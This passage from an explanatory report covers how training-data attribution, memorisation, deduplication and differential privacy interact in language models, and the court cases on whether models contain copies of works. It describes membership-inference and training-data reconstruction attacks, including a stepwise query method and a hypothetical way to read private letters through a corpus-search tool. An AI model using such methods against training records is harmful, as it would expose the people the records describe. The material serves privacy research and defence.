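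The ten most influential pages would account for nearly all of the influence on the recited phrase but only 0.25% of the influence on the inference. Deleting those pages and retraining would stop the recitation but leave the inference almost unchanged. Yet if only titles are listed, the two cases look the same, and a reader could easily conclude that the inference came from just ten pages. Showing the scores would help prevent this mistake. In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, for example, most scores were far below 1.

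Real answers don't always fit these two groups. Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on calculations, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in their larger model, the top documents had a slightly larger share of the total influence for calculations than for factual answers. This may be noise, although they also suggest that models need to see a fact in many documents before they memorise it. A factual answer can therefore have many sources too, so a list of sources should show each document's influence score and its share of the total influence.

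### Easy to extract but hard to attribute

Memorised text is easiest to trace when it is rare. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied sequences that Pythia models can reproduce. When a sequence had more than five copies in the training data, training on other text tended to undo the memorisation, so the model needed repeated exposure. Other text interfered little with sequences that had up to five copies, which may be why the models retained them without much repetition. The evidence is limited to 32 sequences of each kind and simulated training steps. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, adds that text apparently memorised from one copy is often a template that the model can fill in.

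The claim fails for text with many copies. Repetition makes text easier to extract, but removing one copy changes very little, as with two identical sentences. Among news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorisation.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured memorisation and influence in one experiment. They trained 1,000 copies of a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of a question-and-answer dataset. The dataset included 1,000 unique records and another 100 that each appeared in five versions, the original and four variants that each had one token of the answer changed.

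| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the generated answer to the original, from 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The models came much closer to reproducing answers that had near-duplicates, yet each of those records had only about a third as much self-influence. In the case Meeus and colleagues plotted, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four near-duplicates. The ratio in the last row of the table could be useful in an attribution tool, since a value close to 1 is a sign that the top document may be one of several similar sources.

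The two measures can also disagree for reasons other than copies. Ghosh and colleagues compared three strings of different frequency, and for the counterfactual measure they removed every copy of a string from the comparison model's training data. When a string counted as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed level, the most frequent string was memorised after 6 passes through the data and the others after 10 and 12. The counterfactual measure reversed this order. A common string shares more of its structure with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it. The exact order depended on the language.

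Whether someone can trace a text therefore depends on how distinctive it is as well as how often it occurs:

| Kind of text | Easy to extract | Self-influence of one copy | Influence of all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare passage that the model can recite | Yes | High | High |
| Rare passage that the model only predicts better | No | High | High |
| Distinctive passage with many copies | Yes | Low | High |
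| Stock phrase or template | Yes | Low | Low |

A developer could treat the forty websites that carry the county history as one source and measure the effect of removing them all from the training data. That could identify the county history as the origin of a sentence, but not the particular website. Grouping the copies wouldn't help with a stock phrase, because the model would still write something similar after training on everything else.

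### What removing duplicates changes

Developers often remove repeated text from a corpus before training. This step, called deduplication, makes extraction much harder. Xiong and colleagues report that models trained on an original corpus generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on a deduplicated one.

However, deduplication can raise the self-influence of the remaining copy, because no other copy can take its place. If a text has forty copies and each model is trained on a random quarter of the data, the other 39 copies are all absent from only about 1 in 75,000 subsets. After deduplication, whether a model is trained on the text depends on the one remaining copy.

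After deduplication, the model must still learn something from the remaining copy for there to be any influence to trace. If it needed twenty copies to learn a sentence, memorisation and influence will probably both be low. The unique records in Meeus and colleagues' experiment suggest that a record can also be hard to extract and still clearly affect the model. They didn't deduplicate a corpus, though, and a single record matters much more in a small fine-tuning set than in pretraining.

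Removing only exact copies from the training data leaves much of the memorisation in place. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which near-duplicates added about 80% as much memorisation as exact copies. If many websites carried lightly edited versions of the county history, the model might still recite it, and the influence would still be split among those versions.

### When less memorisation leaves less to trace

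Deduplication can make the source of a text easier to identify, but limiting how much a model learns from any single record makes it harder. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split a fine-tuning set in half and trained a reference model on one half. They then trained a second model on the other half, with a penalty whenever it gave a token a much higher probability than the reference model did. This version of the counterfactual comparison takes less compute because it uses two models instead of hundreds.

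The penalty reduced memorisation of personal details in student essays and clinical cases almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of quality. This is consistent with Feldman's argument, because a patient's random identifier doesn't help diagnose the next patient, so a model loses little by not storing it. But an unusual case may resemble future ones, and Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups.

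If a model barely depends on any single record, leave-one-out influence will be small for every record. Differential privacy guarantees this mathematically, and *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* proves that the guarantee also limits counterfactual memorisation. Low influence scores then describe the model accurately and do not mean that the attribution method has failed. The model will also reproduce less training text verbatim, so a corpus search will find fewer long matches, although documents can still support the model's answers.

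Large groups of records can still have a strong effect. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens as the number of deleted records grows. A model trained this way could still learn, from thousands of pages, that lighthouse keepers were often former teachers. Each of those pages would have an influence score close to zero. That score would be correct, because deleting one page would change almost nothing, but it wouldn't show that the developer had never used the page.

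## What published attributions reveal and what protecting them costs

Attribution tools are most likely to single out rare records, because few other examples can take their place. This is useful to a developer but can harm the person the record describes. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' notes and shows users the five notes that most influenced each answer, anyone who asks about an unusual illness might see a real patient's notes. Even if the hospital withheld the text, confirming that a particular woman's notes were in the training data would reveal that she had been a patient there.

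Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Attackers usually rely on indirect signs, such as a lower loss on examples the model trained on. A list of influential training examples can show them directly that a record was included.

### Recovering records from lists of examples

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how much such lists reveal. They trained simple classifiers on three datasets: photographs of dogs and fish, records for predicting people's incomes, and hospital records. Each training set had only 1,800 or 2,000 examples, so they could calculate influence exactly by retraining without each one. They then submitted every training example as a query and checked whether it appeared in the list of most influential examples for its own prediction. The table shows how often it did:

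| Dataset | Top 1 shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Incomes | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Hospital | 33% | 63% | 75% |

When the system shows five examples, someone who already has a patient's record could therefore confirm nearly two thirds of the time that it was in the hospital training set. There are no false positives, since the system shows only real training examples. As training sets grew, the share of examples exposed fell slowly, but the number exposed rose.

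Some small groups were at much higher risk. Birds made up 0.6% of the animal photographs, and 84% of them appeared in their own top five. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital patients, and all of them appeared in theirs. Each training set had only about four of these children, so the exact figure means little, but the result fits Feldman's argument that models have to memorise unusual cases.

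The income data had exceptions, with only 1% of people under 20 and 16% of Black people appearing in their own top five, compared with 21% overall. Shokri and colleagues point out that almost nobody under 20 had a high income, so the classifier could predict their incomes without relying on any one record. Belonging to a small group therefore makes people more likely to appear in their own top five mainly when it makes their records hard to predict from the others.

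An attacker may also start without any records and try to recover the whole training set. Random queries work badly, because a few peculiar or mislabelled examples dominate the lists. Shokri and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this:

1. Submit a query and note the most influential training example.
2. Use nearby queries to work out where that example has no influence.
3. Submit the next query from that region, so that a different example comes top.

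This attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 animal photographs, but only about 92 of the 2,000 income records and 81 of the 2,000 hospital records. Each recovered example uses up one dimension of the input, so the attack can't recover many more examples than the input has features. The photographs had 2,048 features each, while the income and hospital records had 104 and 127. Submitting every revealed record as the next query worked somewhat better on the hospital data, typically recovering a little over a tenth of the records.

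### From small classifiers to chatbots

These percentages don't carry over to language models. The reconstruction attack depends on the simple mathematics of the classifiers, and in a corpus of billions, a typical document competes with far more others for a place in the top five. But a chatbot user can write a very specific query, such as the opening of a document. If the model has memorised the rest, that document could well rank first.

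Corpus search may be easier to exploit. If a company ran a tool like OLMoTrace over a secret corpus, a user could ask the chatbot to repeat a sentence, and the tool would search the corpus for it. A distinctive match would confirm that the sentence was in the corpus, and the tool would show an excerpt of the text around it. Someone with one sentence of a private letter could read further into the letter by asking the chatbot to repeat the last line of each excerpt.

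Researchers have hardly tested such attacks. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey published in September, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's behaviour. It lists only one that used the influence of training records, and its attacker needed inside access to the model and the training process. The survey includes Shokri and colleagues' paper for its main experiments, which concern explanations that highlight parts of the input. Most of the evidence comes from tables and images, and little comes from language models. The lack of demonstrated attacks on chatbot attributions is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

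Oksuz and colleagues also warn that protecting one kind of output can leave another exposed. In one study they describe, a defence disguised a classifier's confidence scores but not its explanations. Attacks that used the explanations still achieved an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89. The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similarly, a filter that stops a chatbot from reciting private text does little good if the attribution panel beside the answer displays that text.

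### What a score reveals without any text

Even if a developer hides the training text and publishes only scores, the scores can still reveal information about the data, because each record's score depends on the other records. In the earlier example of two identical documents, each had a Shapley value of 1/2, whereas a single copy would have had a value of 1. If a patient sells her record to a data marketplace and sees its value fall by half, she could guess that someone with nearly the same rare condition has just joined.

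Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inference in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*. They used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new example by a vote among the most similar training examples and allow exact Shapley values to be computed quickly. The attacker tried to tell from changes in the values whether a record was in the training set. Over nine datasets and eight settings, the AUC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.77 and was mostly below 0.65. That is a modest leak, but the researchers did not try to find the best possible attack.

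A record's value to the model is also a poor guide to its exposure. In *WaKA*, Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues (2024) studied membership inference against nearest-neighbour classifiers. They found that an attack's success on a record was more closely related to the record's effect on the classifier's prediction for that same record than to its contribution to overall accuracy. Records that made the classifier worse were also highly exposed. A payment scheme that protected only its most valuable contributors would leave the people behind these records unprotected.

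Deleting the most exposed records may not solve the problem either. Mesana and colleagues describe an "onion effect", known from earlier work on neural networks, in which removing one layer of vulnerable records makes others vulnerable. This makes sense if a record is exposed when it has no close substitutes, because deleting its neighbours leaves it more isolated.

### What differential privacy guarantees

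Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a developer releases. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

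The guarantee also covers anything calculated from the trained model alone, such as its answer to a question. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record would give a certain answer with probability 0.01. If δ is close to 0, adding the record can raise that probability to at most

$$0.01 \times e^{0.1} \approx 0.011$$

when ε is 0.1. When ε is 4, the limit is

$$0.01 \times e^{4} \approx 0.55$$

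Both models would be differentially private, but the weaker guarantee allows one record to turn an unlikely answer into the most likely one.

The same inequality limits leave-one-out influence. Let p(D) be the probability of an answer after training on D, averaged over the randomness of training, and let the loss be −log p. The influence of record z on query q is then log p(D) − log p(D∖z). The definition applies in both directions, with and without the record, so if δ is 0,

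$$-\varepsilon \leq I(z, q) \leq \varepsilon$$

An ε of 0.1 keeps every record's influence on every answer between −0.1 and 0.1, whereas an ε of 4 allows values up to 4. In Grosse and colleagues' largest model, estimated influence scores above 0.1 were rare even without such a guarantee. A strict limit would therefore mostly affect the few documents that an answer depends on heavily, which are also the easiest to trace.

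A weak differential privacy guarantee can still prevent extraction. Suppose a patient's random nine-digit number has a one in a billion chance of appearing in the model's output when her record is absent from the training data. With an ε of 4 and δ near 0, including her record can raise that chance to at most about 55 in a billion, so an attacker would need at least about 18 million tries on average. Her record could therefore have a large relative effect on the model's output even though the model would almost never reveal the number.

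### When a person has several records

The limit grows quickly when a person has several records. Adding k records one at a time can multiply the probability by e^ε at each step, so the total factor is e^(kε). The next table shows how likely an answer can become if its probability without any of the records is 0.01:

| ε for one record | One record | Seven records | Forty records |
|---|---|---|---|
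| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.074 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

If forty websites carry the county history, an ε of 0.1 for each page protects the group only as well as an ε of 4 protects a single page. Likewise, a hospital that protects each note separately gives much less protection to a patient with forty notes than to a patient with one. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record, but then it has to hide a larger contribution. These figures are worst-case limits, and the actual effect of the records may be much smaller.

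### A language model trained this way

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in 2025. At the time it was the largest model with downloadable parameters whose whole training was differentially private, according to Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute a gradient for each training sequence and shorten any that exceeds a fixed length.
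2. Add the gradients together.
3. Add random noise to the total before updating the parameters.

Clipping shortens the gradients to limit what one sequence can contribute, and the noise then hides most of that contribution. VaultGemma's noise had a spread in each direction of about 0.6 times the longest gradient allowed, but each step combined roughly 518,000 sequences. A pattern that many sequences share can therefore stand out from noise that hides a detail found in only one. Private training needs very large batches for this reason, and Google used 2,048 chips to train a fairly small model.

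VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records. Seven copies of a sequence therefore have a combined ε of up to 14, which allows almost any change in the output. A novel of 100,000 tokens would fill about 98 sequences even if it occurred only once, so the guarantee provides very little protection for the book as a whole.

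In practice, the model seems to retain far less than this worst case allows. Sinha and colleagues prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no memorised text, even allowing for small differences. All the earlier Gemma models they compared it with reproduced some of their training text.

Private training greatly reduced accuracy. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a test of trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. An older GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.0%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

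In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked the same models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were accurate, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods. A Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, but it had twice as many parameters. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though GPT-2's training data was older than the articles.

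Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models tended to make false claims rather than leave out what they hadn't learned, which would do less harm. The noise added during training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. If only one page in the corpus named the lighthouse keeper's former job, a model like VaultGemma would probably not learn it, but might still guess.

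In a smaller test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. This shows that noise added for privacy can prevent a model from learning even frequently repeated facts. It can't be a general rule, since VaultGemma learned many facts with an ε of 2. The experiment used a small synthetic dataset with only five facts for each level of repetition, and noise does more damage when there are fewer examples to average over.

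Private training also doesn't make an attribution tool private. The privacy guarantee covers what someone can calculate from the model, but a tool that displays influential passages has to read the training data itself. A developer who added OLMoTrace to a model like VaultGemma would still show people the original text, and would have to protect the attributions separately to protect the records.

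### Why noise overwhelms influence scores

Fu and colleagues explain why adding noise to influence scores before publishing them works badly. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest difference that any one record could make, and influence scores are heavy-tailed, which means that most are close to zero but a few are enormous.

The inverse Hessian is largely responsible, because it magnifies gradients in flat directions. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, most curvature values were between −0.01 and 0.01. Most gradients barely point along the flattest directions, but the few that do get huge scores. Fu and colleagues sampled 100 training examples and found that most scores were tightly clustered around zero, but a few were several orders of magnitude larger. The size of the noise depends on these outliers, even though most people's scores are tiny.

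Damping, which adds a constant λ to each curvature value, doesn't limit the multipliers enough. If no curvature value is negative, the multiplier in any direction is at most 1/λ. But researchers usually choose λ between 0.001 and 0.1 to keep the scores accurate, so the limit is still between 10 and 1,000. If some values are negative, as in this network, damping may not guarantee any limit.

Clipping the gradients guarantees a limit, but no choice of limit works well. Suppose four records have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 5 and 10. If clipping caps scores at 0.02, the last three look identical, even though the fourth record was 500 times as influential as the second. If it caps them at 10, the two largest scores remain distinct, but hiding a difference of 10 takes noise of about 10 when ε is 1. That much noise would obscure the scores of 0.01 and 0.02. In Fu and colleagues' test, even tight clipping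 left the largest possible change bigger than the average score.

Changing one record can affect the Shapley values of the others, even though the method averages over many subsets of the data, because those subsets include the changed record. Fu and colleagues changed one label in a small dataset of handwritten digits and recalculated all the values, using five ways of sampling the subsets. The largest change was between 1 and 5 times the average value for four of the sampling methods and over 100 times for the simplest.

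### How much of the list changes

TracIn, which adds up gradient products along the training run, avoids some of these problems because it needs only the saved checkpoints, the query and the record it is scoring. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy and the guarantee covers all the checkpoints, a record's owner can learn the record's score without further loss of privacy for the other people in the training data. Influence functions don't have this advantage, because the Hessian depends on everyone's raw data.

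Fu and colleagues tested how private training affects such scores. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise, and a comparison model without noise. For each of a sample of test images, they listed the 100 training images with the highest scores under each model and counted how many were on both lists. They used TracIn and a related method that takes some curvature into account:

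| Privacy guarantee | TracIn | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 68 | 52% | 39% |
| ε = 7 | 46% | 41% |
| ε = 4 | 47% | 41% |

Two random lists of 100 from 50,000 training images would share only 0.2% of their entries on average, so the private models preserved a good deal of information. They were also nearly as good as the ordinary model at finding mislabelled images. But if the lists determined who got paid, about half the recipients would change.

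The mismatch between the lists may come from the privacy noise, the random seed or both, because training without the noise also varies with the seed. Fu and colleagues didn't compare the lists from two noise-free models trained with different seeds, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. The comparison model also used clipping, so clipping alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

The table suggests that ordinary randomness may account for much of the mismatch. The noise was five times as strong at an ε of 4 as at an ε of 68, yet the overlap fell by only 5 percentage points for TracIn and rose slightly for the other method. But even the weakest noise may have been enough to cause most of the mismatch. In Wang and Jia's earlier experiment, leave-one-out rankings from different seeds had almost no correlation, but that experiment used a different method and a different measure of agreement.

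Training a few more models without noise would show how much of the mismatch comes from privacy noise. If their lists shared about half of their entries, the noise would have caused very little of it, and if they shared 90%, the noise would have caused most of it. In the first case, a payment scheme would have an equally serious problem without privacy protection, because its payments would depend heavily on the random seed.

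### What to release, and to whom

Telling each owner only her own record's score removes the most obvious leak, since she already knows what the record contains. This would suit a patient who wants to know whether her notes affected a model, but not a reader who wants to know where an answer came from. The score can still reveal something about other people, as the nearest-neighbour attack showed. Owners can also pool their scores, or one person can register under several names.

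If the developer adds noise to each score separately, the privacy losses accumulate, so publishing 1,000 scores with an ε of 0.1 each could bring the total ε to as much as 100. Training the model privately and using TracIn avoids this accumulation for scores sent to individual owners, but not for a published list of everyone's scores, because calculating that list requires direct access to all the private records.

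Fu and colleagues point out that sending an influence score to the owner of a training record also leaks information about the query, because the score depends on the query's gradient. If a chatbot company told a novelist which answers her book had influenced, she might learn what its users had been asking. Giving her only the sum of her scores over many users' questions would reveal less about any one question, but also less about how the model had used her book.

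Wang and colleagues made nearest-neighbour Shapley values easier to keep private by changing the classifier to consider all training examples within a fixed distance of the query, rather than a fixed number of the closest ones. The Shapley values then depend on only three counts of records. Adding one record changes each count by at most 1, so a little noise can hide the record's presence when the counts are large. The privacy guarantee holds even if data owners pool their scores. The private version was also much better at judging data quality than the original method with noise added.

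The drawback is that these values describe a nearest-neighbour classifier. For text or images, researchers usually apply the method to a neural network's internal representations, but the values still measure how much a record helps classify its neighbours, not what the network would have done if it hadn't been trained on that record. That may be good enough for pricing patient records used to predict a diagnosis, but for the lighthouse answer, the values would mostly measure how closely each record resembles the answer.

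Showing totals for groups of sources makes the noise matter much less. If a publisher has 10,000 pages whose scores average 0.01, and the developer caps each page's score at 0.1, the publisher's total is 100 and one page can change it by at most 0.1. With an ε of 0.1, the noise would typically be about 0.1/0.1 = 1, or 1% of the total. The same noise would be 100 times as large as an average page's score.

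This calculation ignores that adding a page can change other pages' scores by changing the model or the Hessian. The developer would also need to limit that effect, for example by training the model privately. Grouping does little for a clinic with three patients, because the noise needed to hide one patient would be large compared with the clinic's total. Grouping suits publishers who want a share of revenue, but an individual author might learn only how much her publisher's whole catalogue contributed.

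A developer could also show only sources that are already public or whose owners have agreed to disclosure. Readers would still get useful references, and the developer would avoid publishing private text for the first time. However, public sources, such as old court records, can contain personal information.

Ranking all the sources and then hiding the private ones can still leak information. A note that the top source is private, or an unexplained gap in the numbering, could confirm that a patient's record was in the training data. Ranking only the sources the tool is allowed to show avoids this. The scores could still depend on private data through the Hessian, so Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the Hessian from public data. They leave open whether that would give accurate scores for unusual records.

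The tool would list the most influential sources among those the developer can show, which may not include the most influential source overall. If a model learned the lighthouse keeper's story from an unlicensed book, the tool might list a tourist website instead. This is a serious limitation in copyright disputes, because the omitted works include those that a developer used without permission.

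## When memorised text counts as a copy in law

A developer that trained on a book without permission has a reason to keep the book out of its attribution tool, because any trace to the book would show that the developer had used it. The trace might also help to prove a second infringement, by the model itself. Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and a model whose parameters contain a copy of a memorised book may infringe that right even if nobody ever gets it to produce the text.

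*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the consequences under US law. Mark Lemley is a law professor who has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, and A. Feder Cooper led the extraction study of 200 books. If the parameters contained the book, everyone who downloaded the model would make another copy of it. A court could award damages or even order the developer to destroy the model, as the New York Times has requested for GPT models that incorporate its articles. Removing only the book would be very difficult, perhaps impossible. If the parameters contained no copy, the author could still sue over the training dataset and any outputs that reproduced the book, but probably not over the model itself.

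### Nine songs and some simple questions

On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled that two OpenAI models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The claimant was GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers.

OpenAI didn't dispute that its training data included the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first two verses. They used GPT-4 and customised versions of GPT-4o, and the chatbot did not search the web to answer. The lawyers had told the customised versions that these models were experts who could reproduce all song lyrics correctly and in full. The answers contained some changes, but the judges found the lyrics clearly recognisable.

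OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these outputs. To show how a user can do this, it submitted a puzzle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying 6 by 6. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs, "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges accepted that users can provoke an output, but found GEMA's questions nothing like the puzzle. Whoever wrote the puzzle had to know the lines already, whereas GEMA's lawyers supplied little more than a title. The judges also found the lyrics too long and complex to have appeared by chance. They held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the outputs.

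GEMA's test was closer to ordinary use than most extraction research, in which the prompt is a passage from the work itself. It was also much less precise, because it didn't measure how often the model reproduced the lyrics. The judges didn't require this measurement.

### From the output to the parameters

The judges reasoned that the parameters must contain the lyrics if the lyrics were in the training data and came out in response to simple questions, and neither chance nor the prompts could explain this. They then had to decide whether that made the model a copy. EU law defines reproduction broadly, to include copies "in any form". German courts ask whether the work has a physical form from which people can perceive it, directly or with the help of a device.

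OpenAI objected that nobody could identify the particular data in the model that corresponded to a song. The judges considered it unnecessary to do so, and compared the model to two kinds of compressed file. An MP3 file discards part of the original sound but still counts as a copy of the music, and a progressive JPEG scatters the information about a picture through the file. For the judges, it was enough that the model could recognisably reproduce the lyrics by generating likely sequences of tokens.

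The comparison is weak because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while a chatbot can answer the same question differently. GEMA replied that the parameters don't change after training, so the same prompt always leads to the same probabilities. The variation comes from the software that picks a token, and OpenAI could turn it off. This is technically correct, but it shows only that the model is stable, and the lyrics could still be hard to extract.

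OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining. EU law allows developers to copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns, unless the owner has reserved that right. The judges accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a training dataset, but not copies that remained in the model, because these served no further analysis. They added that if developers can't yet prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

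That last point could affect nearly every developer. Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can eliminate memorisation. Google's tests found no memorised text in VaultGemma, but the model was much less accurate than ordinary models.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose how much it had reproduced them and what it had earned, and to pay damages. OpenAI appealed. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, reported that the company had stressed the impact of a ruling that treats its models as copies of training data. The case was still under appeal on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

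### The ruling against Suno

GEMA won a second case before the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and no one disputed that all six were in Suno's training data. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that the outputs largely matched the songs in melody, harmony and rhythm. A musical match is harder to check than a match between two texts, and the judges did their own musicological analysis, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

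In a defence similar to OpenAI's, Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. The court found that relatively simple prompts had been enough to produce them, as Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains. The judges again concluded that the model had memorised the works, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files.

This ruling went further than the first. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements by Suno: copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and reproducing the songs in outputs. The German judges applied US law to the training copies and found that they were not protected by fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. According to The Freelance, the judges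 also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. As of 7 September 2026, Suno could still appeal.

### Why Getty Images lost in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued over the use of its photographs. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

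The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. The judge accepted that a model could be an "article" for this purpose, even though it is intangible. But she held that a model is an infringing copy only if it contains a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion did not contain one. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes her answer, "In my judgment, it is not," to the question of whether a model becomes an infringing copy because training exposed it to infringing copies.

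The Suno and Getty courts had different cases to decide, although The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the Getty one. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. GEMA set out to prove storage and had outputs to support its claim. The Getty ruling therefore doesn't show what an English judge would decide about a model that reproduces song lyrics. Its requirement that a model contain a copy might help a claimant who could prove memorisation.

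In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether an "infringing copy" has to contain a copy of the work. If it doesn't, a claimant in England might not need evidence of memorisation. The claimant might only have to show that the developer trained on the work and that making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright.

### How easily the text has to come out

The Munich judges cited *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), in which Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that a model can itself be a copy of a work it has memorised. They count a work as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. On this view, extracting the text shows that the model already contained a copy.

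In his paper with Lemley, Cooper still holds that extraction reveals what a model's parameters contain, but the two predict that US courts will find a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning that it is stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce. No US court has yet decided whether a model's parameters meet this definition.

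Lemley and Cooper ask how much a user has to put in to get the text out. Microsoft Word can produce the text of *Hamlet*, but only if the user types it, so nobody would say that Word contains the play. A compressed file returns the whole work on request, and it does count as a copy. They place Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book close to the compressed file, because a short prompt from the opening was enough to get nearly the whole book. The model also trained on *Sandman Slim* but didn't reproduce it in any of their attempts, so they see no copy of that book in a meaningful legal sense.

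Some works fall between these, coming out only after hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a model doesn't contain copies of such works, only the ingredients for making one. They acknowledge that a passage that takes about 1,000 tries under random sampling may come out on the first try if the software looks for the most probable text. A court that asks how easily the text comes out would first have to decide which setting to use.

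The test also depends on the state of research. If someone invents a better extraction method, a model could start to count as a copy of a book without any change to its parameters.

The Munich judges were stricter. They wrote that a copy remains a copy even if it is hard to perceive or if reading it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. This made no difference for the nine songs, since ChatGPT produced them in response to simple questions. But a novel that a model reproduces once in 1,000 tries might count as a copy in Munich and not under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect in the United States.

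Even if a US court found that a model's parameters contain a copy, the developer might not be liable. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could treat the copy as trivial if users can't realistically access it, although this would extend existing law. Fair use could also apply. US courts have so far mostly accepted it for training generative models, and many of the same arguments would apply to a copy that never reaches a user.

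### Does extraction prove that the model holds a copy?

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) reject the inference that a model stores a work because the work can be extracted from it. They agree that a model retains information about its training data, but argue that information alone doesn't make a copy. Their example is an encrypted PDF for which nobody has the key. It holds the same amount of information as the readable file, but arguably isn't a copy because nobody can read the work from it.

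A PDF reader is a standard program that opens any PDF. Haviv and colleagues point out that extracting text from a model, by contrast, is unreliable and requires the researcher to supply part of the answer. For instance, Cooper and his colleagues extracted passages from *The Great Gatsby* using prompts taken from the book. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. The scan contains information about the picture, but the reconstruction also relies on software with built-in information about what pictures look like.

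Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison fails because the model that researchers are testing generates the text itself, with no separate program filling in the gaps. A sound test also rules out the prompt as the source, for example by running the same procedure on books the model can't have seen.

This reply is convincing where a short prompt leads to a long text, because a song's title doesn't contain its second verse, nor a novel's opening the next 300 pages. Haviv and colleagues' objection is stronger against tests that supply 50 tokens to get the next 50.

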